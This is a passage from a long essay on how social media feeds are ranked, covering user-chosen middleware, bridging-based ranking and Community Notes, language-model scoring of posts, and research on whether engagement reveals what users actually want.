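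Bluesky offers a different kind of evidence because its users joined a network that advertises choice. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their study, a personalised feed called "For You" became the network's most liked custom feed. Many people evidently want software to work out what they like, and may object only to who runs it or what it optimises for.

The option to choose a ranking can still be useful to the few people who take it. But most people will keep the default, which someone other than the user has to set. The off switches in the proposed Digital Fairness Act have the same limitation.

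### Friends' data and unpaid work

Middleware also raises a privacy problem that one user's consent cannot solve. A woman may agree to let an outside service read her Facebook feed, but the feed includes her brother's photographs and a friend's post about a divorce, which they shared with her and not with the service. Excluding posts from people who haven't agreed would remove much of what she wants to see. Bluesky largely avoids this problem because its posts are public. On other platforms, an agent running on the user's own phone would reduce it, as long as the friends' posts never left the device.

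It is also unclear who would pay. Bluesky's feed creators are mostly unpaid hobbyists. One developer, whose free tool hosts thousands of feeds, has about 150 sponsors and once received $1,000 from Bluesky, but told Zhou and colleagues that donations no longer cover server costs. The creator of one of the network's largest news feeds sells advertisements, which make up about 2% of its posts, and estimates earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, half of which goes to other projects on the network. If middleware companies grew large enough to support themselves through advertising, they too would earn more when people scrolled for longer.

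### Harm to people who did not choose

Even a perfectly informed choice can hurt someone else. A man may sincerely want a feed of false rumours about his neighbours and enjoy it for years while it harms them. A parent who chooses videos about fake cures may act on them when a child falls ill.

Users' choices of ranking also affect what other people post. If nine users in ten keep a feed that rewards anger, people who want an audience will keep writing for those nine, and the tenth will still find angry posts among the accounts they follow. Lazar and colleagues describe this sort of problem as a collective-action failure, because people may all want a healthier public debate but none of them can bring it about by changing their own feed.

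Lazar and colleagues are less worried that people will choose to hear only from those who agree with them, because most people could do this now and don't, and users can ask an agent for variety. But the people who most need variety may be the least likely to ask for it. Lazar and colleagues would let policy or technical rules forbid "pathological" designs. Someone would then have to decide which designs those are, and no user can decide that for everyone else.

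## The case for ranking by measured social goods

Laws that stop platforms from counting viewing time, and controls that let users switch off a feed they dislike, don't settle what the default feed should promote. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) asks, if social media feeds should not optimise for engagement, "then what should they optimize for?" The paper, whose contributors include academics and staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, argues that feeds should serve values people can name, such as wellbeing, safety or civic tolerance, and that designers should measure whether they do. Engagement would then be one sign of value among several.

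### From a value to a ranking

Jonathan Stray, who helped create the MySky feed, has worked on the method with colleagues since 2020. The method is a cycle in which people affected by a feed help choose a goal, and the company turns that goal into survey questions for a sample of users. The company trains a model on the answers to predict how other users would respond, and gives those predictions a weight in the value model. Later it surveys people again to measure progress toward the goal. YouTube's "valued watchtime" follows the middle steps of this cycle, but the company chose the goal itself.

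The 2022 paper describes how a news service might make its readers more tolerant of other political views. The service shows paid raters sets of articles and asks whether each set includes constructive contributions from several perspectives. It trains a model to predict the raters' judgements and begins to favour sets that score well in its ranking. After testing this on a small group of users, the service sets a "guardrail", a limit on how much any later change to the product may reduce diversity. It also keeps surveying readers about their attitudes, because a varied feed is only a means to tolerance, and some people harden their views when they encounter opposing ones.

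Surveys are the weak point of this approach. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a workshop of 40 researchers, platform staff and others, notes that people don't open an app to fill in a questionnaire. Asking too often makes them stop answering, and the people who respond differ from those who don't. One workshop suggestion is to pay a panel of users to answer a question every day, which would also show how each person's views change as the feed changes.

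Companies can also fail to measure whether a change improved wellbeing, or keep the results to themselves. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, treats Facebook's 2017 turn to wellbeing as a real case of a platform building such a goal into its system. But a year later Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, observed that nobody had published information on whether Facebook's change had improved people's wellbeing. A predicted survey answer is still a proxy, so a company that doesn't measure the outcome can raise its predictions for years without learning whether wellbeing has improved.

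### Engagement already favours some values

Supporters of ranking by social goods argue that platforms already promote values, though many people's first reaction is that they shouldn't promote any. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) argue that a feed built to excite and surprise favours short-term, individual values such as enjoyment and novelty over values such as caring for others. On this view, the engagement-based feed, which Davila called a mirror, amplifies some of what it reflects.

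Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also built an alternative based on Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of 19 basic human values, some of which conflict, as achievement does with caring. A language model rated how strongly each post in a person's Twitter feed expressed each value. The person gave every value a positive or negative weight, and the system ranked the posts by their weighted totals. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw this feed and their ordinary one side by side, without labels, and could tell which was which. Telling them apart became harder as people adjusted more values at once, but only up to a point.

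Across 188 of these feeds, the rank correlation between the two orders averaged 0.06, which is almost no relation, so the engagement ranking did not reflect what these people said they valued. But a random shuffle would also produce a correlation near zero, so the figure doesn't show which values the ordinary feed favours.

No ranking is neutral, because every ranking favours something, so somebody has to defend the choice of what to favour. But this does not make mutual understanding a better choice than enjoyment, or entitle a company to decide.

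### Approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking is the best-developed way to pursue mutual understanding. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines its aim as increasing understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue productively or cooperate. In practice, most versions rank content higher if it has "diverse approval", meaning approval from people who usually disagree.

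The simplest rule scores an item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used this rule as one of its two methods. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 20% and ranks below a statement that 60% of each group agree with.

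That rule requires someone to sort people into groups first. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, infers how people are divided automatically. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Until March 2022 the system, then called Birdwatch, recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large group that shared a mistaken belief, or an organised campaign, could get a bad note recommended.

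Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model that replaced it. Counting a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, the model predicts every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software has no data on anyone's politics. It starts with the ratings and finds the numbers that best reproduce them. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoints of opposite sign, and a note that only one side likes gets a viewpoint of the same sign as its supporters'. To stop the model from fitting noise, the designers penalised large numbers, and made the penalty five times heavier on the first three terms than on the viewpoints. As a result, the viewpoints account for as much of the ratings as they can, and the note's helpfulness term reflects only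 what is left over. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if that term reached 0.40.

In an invented example, a hundred people rate each of two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1. The overall average is 0.3, and the leniency term is zero because all the raters are equally lenient.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 90 raters at +1 | 90 | 81 |
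| Helpful ratings from the 10 raters at −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Appears publicly? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which is exactly how they voted. For note B it predicts 0.9 for everybody. Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule, but only B passes the new one. (The penalties, which this example leaves out, would lower both scores without changing the result.)

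Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on users outside the programme. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22%. The company used that survey to pick its algorithm, so the 41% is probably an overestimate. In a second survey, in April 2022, the effect was 26%. In live tests, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the posts.

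The switch may also have changed how people rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) studied contributors' ratings around the change of March 2022 and found less polarisation afterwards. Meta's *Community Notes*, on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, now also looks for agreement between contributors with different views.

### The notes nobody sees

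X publishes the Community Notes algorithm and ratings, so outsiders have been able to study the system's failures in unusual detail. The most common failure is that notes never appear publicly. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), only about 10% do, and the share is falling. Of those, 30.2% later disappear, most often from posts on high-stakes topics. Notes are often most needed on claims that are plainly true or false but bitterly disputed. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking in different languages, warns that bridging favours subjects on which people can agree and may neglect such claims.

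Some notes disappear because people organise to rate them unhelpful. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note refuting a post that told a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note appeared about three hours after a volunteer proposed it. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 followers on the messaging app Telegram to rate the note unhelpful, and it disappeared within about a day. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and another.

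The model has some defences. The 2022 version dropped raters if their early ratings too often went against notes' eventual labels, or if others mostly found their own notes unhelpful. These filters removed about half of all raters, which is a large share to exclude from a search for common ground and could include people who were right before everyone else. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the model gives all the remaining raters equal influence once it has allowed for ideology. They propose giving more influence to raters with better judgement.

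The single viewpoint axis is a deeper limitation. In the small American pilot, adding a second axis barely improved the predictions. But *Two Fault Lines* (2026), which reconstructs the system at full scale, finds a second axis that helps predict ratings even on topics left out when fitting it. The current model treats a note that splits people along this axis as mildly partisan and not very good. The paper also warns that a small language community may not have enough raters on both sides for any note to pass.

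These failures would matter less in a feed, where a post does not have to clear a threshold. A platform could add diverse approval to the value model as one more term, and a post with few ratings would lose only that term's contribution. But people would have more incentive to cheat, because cheating could win them an audience instead of just placing a correction under someone else's post.

### Cat videos and protest

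Critics suspect that a feed built on diverse approval would fill up with kitten videos and other things nearly everyone likes, and Ovadya and Thorburn concede that it might. Such videos would raise the measure without improving political debate, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that diverse approval is only one promising signal and that designers should combine it with others. Diverse approval does not require agreement, since a conservative can find a liberal's post fair and still reject its conclusion. A platform could also compare political posts only with one another, so that a thoughtful post about immigration would compete with an insulting one rather than with a kitten video.

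The objection that bridging protects the status quo is harder to answer. A campaign for an unpopular minority may begin with almost no approval from the other side, and may need to offend people before they listen. Left and right can also share a prejudice against the same minority, and posts that express it would then score well. Ovadya and Thorburn accept both points. They say bridging should improve conflict rather than reduce it, and that designers may need to rule out some kinds of agreement. But a score based on approval does not separate posts that are unpopular because they are cruel from posts that are unpopular because they are ahead of public opinion. Platforms therefore have good reason to give bridging only modest weight and to keep other ways for protests to reach people.

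Raters can also approve of the same note without coming to understand each other. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) describes the consensus in Community Notes as a product of classification, since the raters never have to discuss anything. The algorithm finds agreement that already exists. A feed that showed more of this agreement might persuade people that their opponents are more reasonable than they had thought, but the ratings cannot test that effect on readers.

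### Scoring posts with a language model

A platform can also judge a post by what it says, before anyone has reacted to it. Social scientists have spent decades writing precise definitions of things like distrust and hostility so that different researchers code the same text the same way. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) saw that a language model could follow such definitions too. They use the term "societal objective function" for a ranking goal made by turning an established social-science scale into instructions for a model.

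They chose a scale of anti-democratic attitudes with eight parts:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from opponents
- biased judgement of politicised facts

GPT-4 scored how far each post promoted each of these, and the researchers added the eight scores together and moved posts with high totals down the feed. The model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with those of human coders, which is close enough to separate the worst posts from the mildest, but the ranking will misplace many in between. In an online experiment with 558 American partisans and a prepared feed of political posts, this ranking reduced hostility to the other party by a quarter of a standard deviation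 compared with an engagement-based feed. Field tests, such as those in Mediators Foundation's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, are needed to find out whether such effects last on people's real feeds.

Adding the scores together is a value judgement. It puts a post opposing a cross-party deal in the same category of problem as a post excusing violence, although many committed democrats oppose particular deals. One score can also improve while another worsens. Ovadya and Thorburn cite research on an intervention that made people less hostile to the other party but more willing to support violence against it, and a combined score could count that result as progress.

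The language model may also be biased, since Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite evidence that such models tend towards Western and left-leaning positions. Such a model might classify a conservative's anger as contempt and a liberal's as concern, and the ranking would then repeat the error across millions of posts. Older systems have had similar faults. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that software for detecting "toxic" comments could misread posts in ways biased by race and gender, and when people have quoted racist abuse to condemn it, platforms' moderation has treated them as the abusers.

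Agreement with human coders does not rule out partisan bias in the model, because the coders may share it. A better test would have the model and people from both parties score pairs of posts that differ only in which party they attack. Community Notes avoids this bias because its software doesn't analyze the notes' text, but its results depend on which users choose to rate notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a small group of very active raters can affect which notes keep their status.

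Longer instructions can ask a model to balance several aims. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to reorder the 30 videos that YouTube had recommended next to a person, using summaries of those videos and of the last ten the person had watched. They did this for 9,848 stretches of viewing by 97 Americans. When the instructions mentioned only the person's tastes, the models narrowed the range of political views near the top of the list. Two of the three also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had been watching such videos.

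The researchers then told the three models to keep the videos relevant but broaden the range of views and move extreme material down, and all three did. The new order matched people's next choices less well than the purely personal one, but better than YouTube's. Nobody watched these feeds, so the comparison is based on which recommended video most resembled the one the person chose next.

Such labels can be unreliable. When the study's researchers used another prompt to count conspiratorial and extreme videos, human judges agreed with only 62% of the ones it flagged. A platform that demoted every flagged video would wrongly penalise nearly four in ten of them. Better models may reduce the errors, but the two people who first labelled the test videos agreed only moderately with each other, so part of the problem is that the category itself is unclear.

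### Ranking towards a chosen mix

A newspaper editor usually has a simpler aim, such as getting more politics and less celebrity gossip in front of readers. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, offer a method for this called NAILS. Two of them work for the Danish group that publishes the tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, and the team tested NAILS on the paper's data. The method takes the existing prediction that a reader will choose an article and multiplies it by a ratio:

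new score = predicted chance × (target share of the category ÷ current share)

Suppose sport makes up 40% of what the system recommends and news 20%, and the editor wants the reverse. The ratio of the wanted share to the current share is 0.5 for sport and 2 for news, and each story's score is the reader's chance of choosing it multiplied by that ratio. If a reader has a 6% chance of choosing a football report and a 2% chance of choosing a news story, the scores are 3% and 4%, so the news story comes first. For a keener fan with a 12% chance of choosing the football report, the scores are 6% and 4%, so the football still comes first. The editor can therefore change the overall mix while each reader's tastes still affect the ranking. A separate setting between 0 and 1 blends the new ranking with the old.

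Kruse and colleagues report minimal impact on engagement, but they measured how well the ranking predicted clicks in old records and did not test it on live readers. Accuracy rose slightly when they aimed for the mix of categories that editors had already put forward, but generally fell when they aimed for equal shares of every category.

The loss may be small partly because little changed for each reader. With the editors' mix as the target, NAILS cut the average distance between a reader's top ten articles and the target by only about 10% at its best setting. An older method, CaliRec, cut it by 87%. NAILS came much closer to the target across all readers together, because some people got more news and others less. That may satisfy an editor who wants the newspaper as a whole to be balanced, but it won't satisfy one who wants every reader to see some politics.

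Categories are also a crude way to describe what is good for people. A fair report and a misleading one can both count as news, and NAILS will promote them equally unless something else in the formula separates them.

Before adopting any of these rankings, a company would want to know how it affects engagement. Jia and colleagues found that moving anti-democratic posts down did not reduce engagement in their experiment. Ovadya and Thorburn think bridging might lower engagement at first, even if it keeps users for longer. They expect large companies to adopt it only if it is profitable, if it costs nothing or if they face sustained outside pressure, and think competition for attention will make it hard to maintain.

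### Whose good?

Some of these proposals can fairly be called paternalistic, meaning that they override people's choices for their own good. A feed that hid celebrity gossip because its designers thought readers should be better informed would be paternalistic. A feed that ignored a direct request might be too. In their 2022 paper, Stray and colleagues raise, but don't answer, the question of whether a platform that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse that user's request for dieting videos.

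The charge is weaker where the goal comes from the user. If people say in a survey that certain videos were a waste of time, a company that shows them fewer such videos is acting on what they said rather than on what they watched. The 19 sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested go further and let each person decide which values count. But few people would use them. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said that only 1–2% of their users ever adjust a control.

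Moving down posts that encourage political violence is different because it mainly protects other people. A user may enjoy such posts and want more of them, just as a driver may enjoy speeding. The doubt is about who should have the authority to move them down. A company that ranks its feed by the scale of anti-democratic attitudes decides which political opinions spread, and a government that required it to do so would be close to pursuing the "speech nirvana" that the US Supreme Court warned against in *Moody*. Participants in Jia and colleagues' experiments did not see the re-ranked feeds as a threat to free speech, but those feeds came from researchers and had no party in power behind them.

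Supporters usually say that the people affected should choose the goals, perhaps through citizens' assemblies. Stray and colleagues conceded in 2021 that current practice favours the moral views of the systems' designers, who mostly notice the problems that reach their own circles. Involving other people helps with that, but it also brings their disagreements into the design. In the workshops described in KInIT's *Project HERMES*, a Slovak research project, business participants prioritised the organisation's goals and efficiency, while outside participants prioritised users' wellbeing and the effects on society. The developers preferred values they could build into the system, such as accuracy and transparency.

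## Does engagement show what people want?

Many people regret the time they spend scrolling, so their engagement may not show what they want. If it did, companies could avoid much of the argument over whose idea of a good feed should win. The case for relying on engagement rests on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that a person who keeps choosing something presumably wants it. On this view, the feed with the most engagement is also the one its users value most, and any other ranking would serve them less well.

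### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a party example to explain how people can regret what they consume. A guest sits near a bowl of potato chips and soon empties it. The host refills it, although the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

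Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and has some idea of how much it would like to see. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can stop. The paper calls the chance of an item having this effect the content's "moreishness". It treats the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants.

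A visit therefore has two parts. In the first, the user still wants to be there. Each item has a value v but takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W, so the gain is v − W. In the second part the reflective self has had enough and the impulsive self keeps going. These items bring no value and still cost W each. On average:

length of visit = wanted items + unwanted items

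benefit = wanted items × (v − W) − unwanted items × W

If the reflective self has a 90% chance of wanting to continue after each item, it wants ten items on average (1 ÷ 0.1). If the impulsive self has a 50% chance of taking each extra item, the user sees one more item than the reflective self wants on average (0.5 ÷ 0.5). At 90%, the user sees nine more (0.9 ÷ 0.1). The table uses invented values of v = 3 and W = 1.

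| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More interesting | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| More moreish | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Extremely moreish | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

More engagement means less benefit when users don't want the extra items. But a company that sees only the length of visits cannot tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement rises until the user expects opening the app to leave them worse off and stops visiting. This fits the familiar case of a heavy user who suddenly deletes their account.

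Moreish content can also be more enjoyable, so that a little more of it helps the user but a lot more does harm. Engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. For example, someone might watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have served them better. But engagement is a good guide to what users want if, for example, little of the content is moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

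The company in this model aims only to make its users happy, but fails because it misreads their behaviour. Replacing advertising with subscriptions would therefore not be enough to solve the problem. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect real feeds to drift towards moreish content. Impulsive reactions are faster, more frequent and more consistent across people than considered ones, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them best. But neither paper measures how much of people's scrolling is unwanted.

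### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut, and use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group's use was still 12 minutes a day lower than the control group's, so habit evidently explains some of the use.

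The researchers gave another group a tool that blocked an app once the user reached a daily limit they had set. Nobody had to use it, but 89% did, probably because the surveys guided them through setting it up. App use fell by 16% over twelve weeks. People would have paid $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that without it they did not use their phones exactly as they wished.

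Combining these results with an economic model, the researchers estimate that people would spend 31% less time on these apps, or 48 minutes a day less, if they had no problems with self-control. The estimated reduction is under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

So revealed preference is about two-thirds right for the average participant and badly wrong for a minority. The apps are still valuable to users despite overuse. The researchers estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its users. Short videos have spread across every platform since the experiment, which may have made overuse worse.

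### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

People might want less time on a feed and still think it picks the right posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked Twitter users about the posts themselves. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Because each person judged both sets, differences in taste between people cannot explain any gap in ratings between the two sets.

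The table gives the differences between the two feeds, measured in standard deviations (SD) of the ratings. A plus sign means that the engagement-based feed had more of something than the newest-first feed.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

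The engagement-based ranking also showed readers tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 SD each). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets a little better than the newest ones and felt slightly happier after reading them. This gives the companies some support, though an advantage of 0.06 SD is small for such an elaborate system. But people liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest ones. Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

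Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from each person's twenty or so tweets, using the ten they said they most wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed. However, nearly all of the political improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore leave people hearing mostly from those they agree with.

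The researchers fixed much of this by putting the less hostile tweets first when a reader wanted several equally. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without increasing the share from the reader's own side. Like Jia and colleagues' ranking, it adds a social goal to the user's wishes. A real platform might do better, because it could look for civil posts by opponents among thousands of candidates, whereas the researchers had only twenty, half of them chosen for engagement.

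The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they judged tweets one at a time, which differs from scrolling past them. Twitter's recommendations had also influenced whom they followed, so the newest-first feed did not purely reflect their own choices.

### What keeps people coming back

Platforms can observe whether people return month after month, which a survey of twenty tweets cannot measure. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, universities and elsewhere, and adds evidence from published studies and leaked documents.

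Some of the evidence favours the companies. Several platforms kept groups of users on roughly newest-first feeds for long periods, and those users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return, even after months or years. Users in Twitter's long-term holdout group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In a similar test in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

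In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so returning is better evidence of value than staying a long time. Habit weakens that inference, because people also return to things they are trying to give up. The ranked feeds in these comparisons also used much more than engagement, including measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues define these as scores that depend on the item and not on the viewer, such as how likely the item is to be spam or clickbait.

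Facebook and YouTube tested those quality measures separately, each using a holdout group. Facebook removed many of the measures for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than everyone else and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the holdout group's.

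A company that had stopped either test after a few weeks would have concluded that people wanted the clickbait. These results weaken the case for using engagement to measure what people want, but they also weaken the case for a law, since both companies stood to gain in the long run by correcting the mistake. The workshop's participants found that quality and engagement often conflict, especially on politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

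Five of the seven platforms also used surveys about individual posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer "is this worth your time?", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with better long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

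### Surveys mislead too

Defenders of engagement can reply that survey answers are no more reliable than clicks. Participants in the workshop had often found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" On five-point scales, people give almost everything a four or a five. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

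Companies can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company settled on asking whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Choosing a question on that basis may make sense for demoting false posts but is ill-suited to finding out what users want.

Feeds also rely mostly on predicted answers, and the predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. People may also give the answer they would like to be true. Someone can sincerely ask for more documentaries and then never feel like watching one.

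These are good reasons not to rank by surveys alone, but they do not show that engagement measures value. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a small number of survey answers to check what the behaviour means. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop consuming, and the platform should help people stop. They advise against simply minimising regret, because a feed that nobody opened would cause the least regret.

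### Taking the app away

Researchers can also test whether people feel better without the app, instead of studying which posts they want. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that a large team, including Meta staff, ran before the 2020 American election. The team recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users. They paid about a quarter of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Afterwards everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

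Staying off Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD and staying off Instagram by 0.041 SD (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant after correction for the many outcomes tested. For comparison, the average psychological treatment in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 SD.

The average user seems to be slightly happier without Facebook, which is odd given that people choose to use it every day. But the experiment mostly compared Facebook and Instagram with other apps, not with offline activities, because people who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment also didn't change what their friends were doing.

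How much people want to be on a platform depends a great deal on what their friends do. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices. The researchers first asked about leaving by themselves, then about leaving when every participating student at their university was also being paid to leave. Finally, they asked what it would be worth to the students to have all the participants, including themselves, taken off the platform.

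| Average value | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted for leaving if the others left too | $40 | $36 |
| What users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| What non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $67 | $39 |

These students get a lot out of both apps by the usual measure (first row). Yet 64% of TikTok's users and 48% of Instagram's would have been better off if the app did not exist. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, people wanted to keep them, so the wording of the questions alone does not explain the result. These figures are from the 2023 version of the study. The published version (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion.

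The mass departure would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up, and participants put the chance of that at about 45% for Instagram. They may therefore have been partly expressing an opinion. Their answers also concern whether a platform should exist, not how it should rank posts.

Even so, the study reveals a gap in the argument from revealed preference that does not depend on weak self-control. Each student may be right that staying is better than being the only one to leave. The company would then have excellent retention and could truthfully tell a court that its users choose to be there. Better settings would not help much, because changing one person's feed does not get their friends to leave.

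### The dispute over adolescents

Most of these experiments studied adults, but the fiercest argument is about teenagers. Those who blame social media point to rising rates of anxiety, depression and self-harm. Lerman says meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, consistently find that heavier users of digital platforms have worse mental health, but accepts that researchers still disagree about cause and effect.

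Some of the best evidence that social media affects mental health comes from Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005. The economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. However, as Allcott and colleagues note, Facebook had no news feed at the time, so engagement-based ranking cannot have been the reason.

In a Dutch study described by Bernard (2026) in *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*, 479 people aged 14 to 18 answered questions every day for 100 days about their social media use, wellbeing, self-esteem and closeness to friends. For almost 60%, heavier use went with worse answers on at least two of the last three measures and better answers on none. Another 13.6% had a mixture of better and worse answers. TikTok, YouTube and, a little less clearly, Instagram tended to go with worse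 answers, while WhatsApp and Snapchat more often went with better ones or no change. This roughly fits the idea that feeds do more harm than messages from friends, but teenagers may also turn to TikTok on days when they already feel low.

Less rigorous studies suggest that breaks from social media may improve mental health. HotNews' *Efectul pe care îl are asupra creierului o pauză de o săptămână* reports on 295 Americans aged 18 to 24 who cut their use from almost two hours a day to about half an hour for a week. Their symptoms of depression fell by 24.8% and their symptoms of anxiety by 16.1%. The participants had chosen to take the break, so they probably expected it to help.

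In May 2026, about 300 British families tried a month of social media restrictions for a government-commissioned study. According to LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested*, the families reported better sleep and concentration, but many of the young people felt cut off from friends and plans. The researchers thought restrictions were more likely to last when families saw them as a shared norm, which fits Bursztyn and colleagues' findings. The evidence came from interviews, and the government announced a ban for under-16s before publishing the results.

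Sceptics think the link is too weak to justify such laws. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues that, after allowing for neuroticism, family and school, time on social media predicts almost nothing about a young person's mental health. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, Ferguson (2026) also denies that there is any academic consensus on harm or addiction. Four recent experiments support the sceptics. Across more than 870 young adults, telling participants to keep their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health (Dolan (2026), *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*).

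But most of the people told to cut back went over their limits, so these experiments measure the effect of the advice more than the effect of using social media less. In the 2020 experiment on phone use, where payments did cut use substantially, wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

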